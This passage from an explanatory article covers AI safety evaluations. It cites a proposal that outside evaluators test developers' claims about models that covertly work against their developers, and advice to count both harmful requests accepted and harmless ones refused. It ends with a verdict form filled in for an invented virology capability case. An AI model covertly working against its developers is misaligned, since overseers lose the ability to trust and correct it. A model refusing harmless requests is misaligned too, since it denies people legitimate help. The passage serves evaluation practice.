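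Outside evaluators also need a claim precise enough to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. The proposal concerns models that covertly work against their developers, but it would suit other hazards too. An experiment could disprove "This model cannot help a novice complete these laboratory steps", but not "we consider the risk acceptable".

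Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. A good result on such an evaluation therefore can't show that a model is below a capability threshold.

Much of the advice still applies to capability tests. According to Ryan, Anthropic prioritises defining what a test should measure before running it, checking AI graders against human judgement and reporting uncertainty. The company also recommends counting both the harmful requests a model accepts and the harmless ones it rejects. A model that handles the first message safely may respond unsafely by the fifth, so a verdict about refusals should state how many messages the testers sent.

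### A form for recording a verdict

The form below is filled in for the invented virology case, with a few details added. The developer had decided beforehand that a score below 50% would rule out meaningful help to novices.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Flag** | The new model scored 60% on 200 virology questions. The old one scored 45%. |
| **Model and conditions** | Release candidate, ordinary refusals active, same harness and computing budget for both models. |
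| **Explanations excluded** | Leaked answers as the whole cause: the new model still scored 10 points higher on fresh questions (55% against 45%). Scoring error: experts re-marked a sample and agreed with the grader. |
| **Evidence for the named hazard** | Virology rose 4 points more than harmless biology, with a standard error of 7. No evidence yet from people using the model. |
| **Remaining rivals** | General improvement, fewer refusals and chance. |
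| **Verdict** | Meaningful help to novices cannot be ruled out, so the developer treats the threshold as reached. Cause of the rise not established. |
| **Safeguards** | Monitoring for all misuse, and a narrow filter for hazardous virology. |
| **Test that would change the conclusion** | *On the cause:* safeguards-off variants of both models answer about 2,400 virology questions and 2,400 matched controls. A gap of less than 4 points between the two rises would favour general improvement. *On the threshold:* a trial large enough to detect a 50% increase in novices' success at a safe stand-in task. If it found no such increase, the developer would reconsider the label. |
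| **Disagreements** | One reviewer thinks that the 50% level was too low, because a model can pass it without being useful in a laboratory. |
| **Review date** | Three months after release, or before the next model's release if that comes sooner. |
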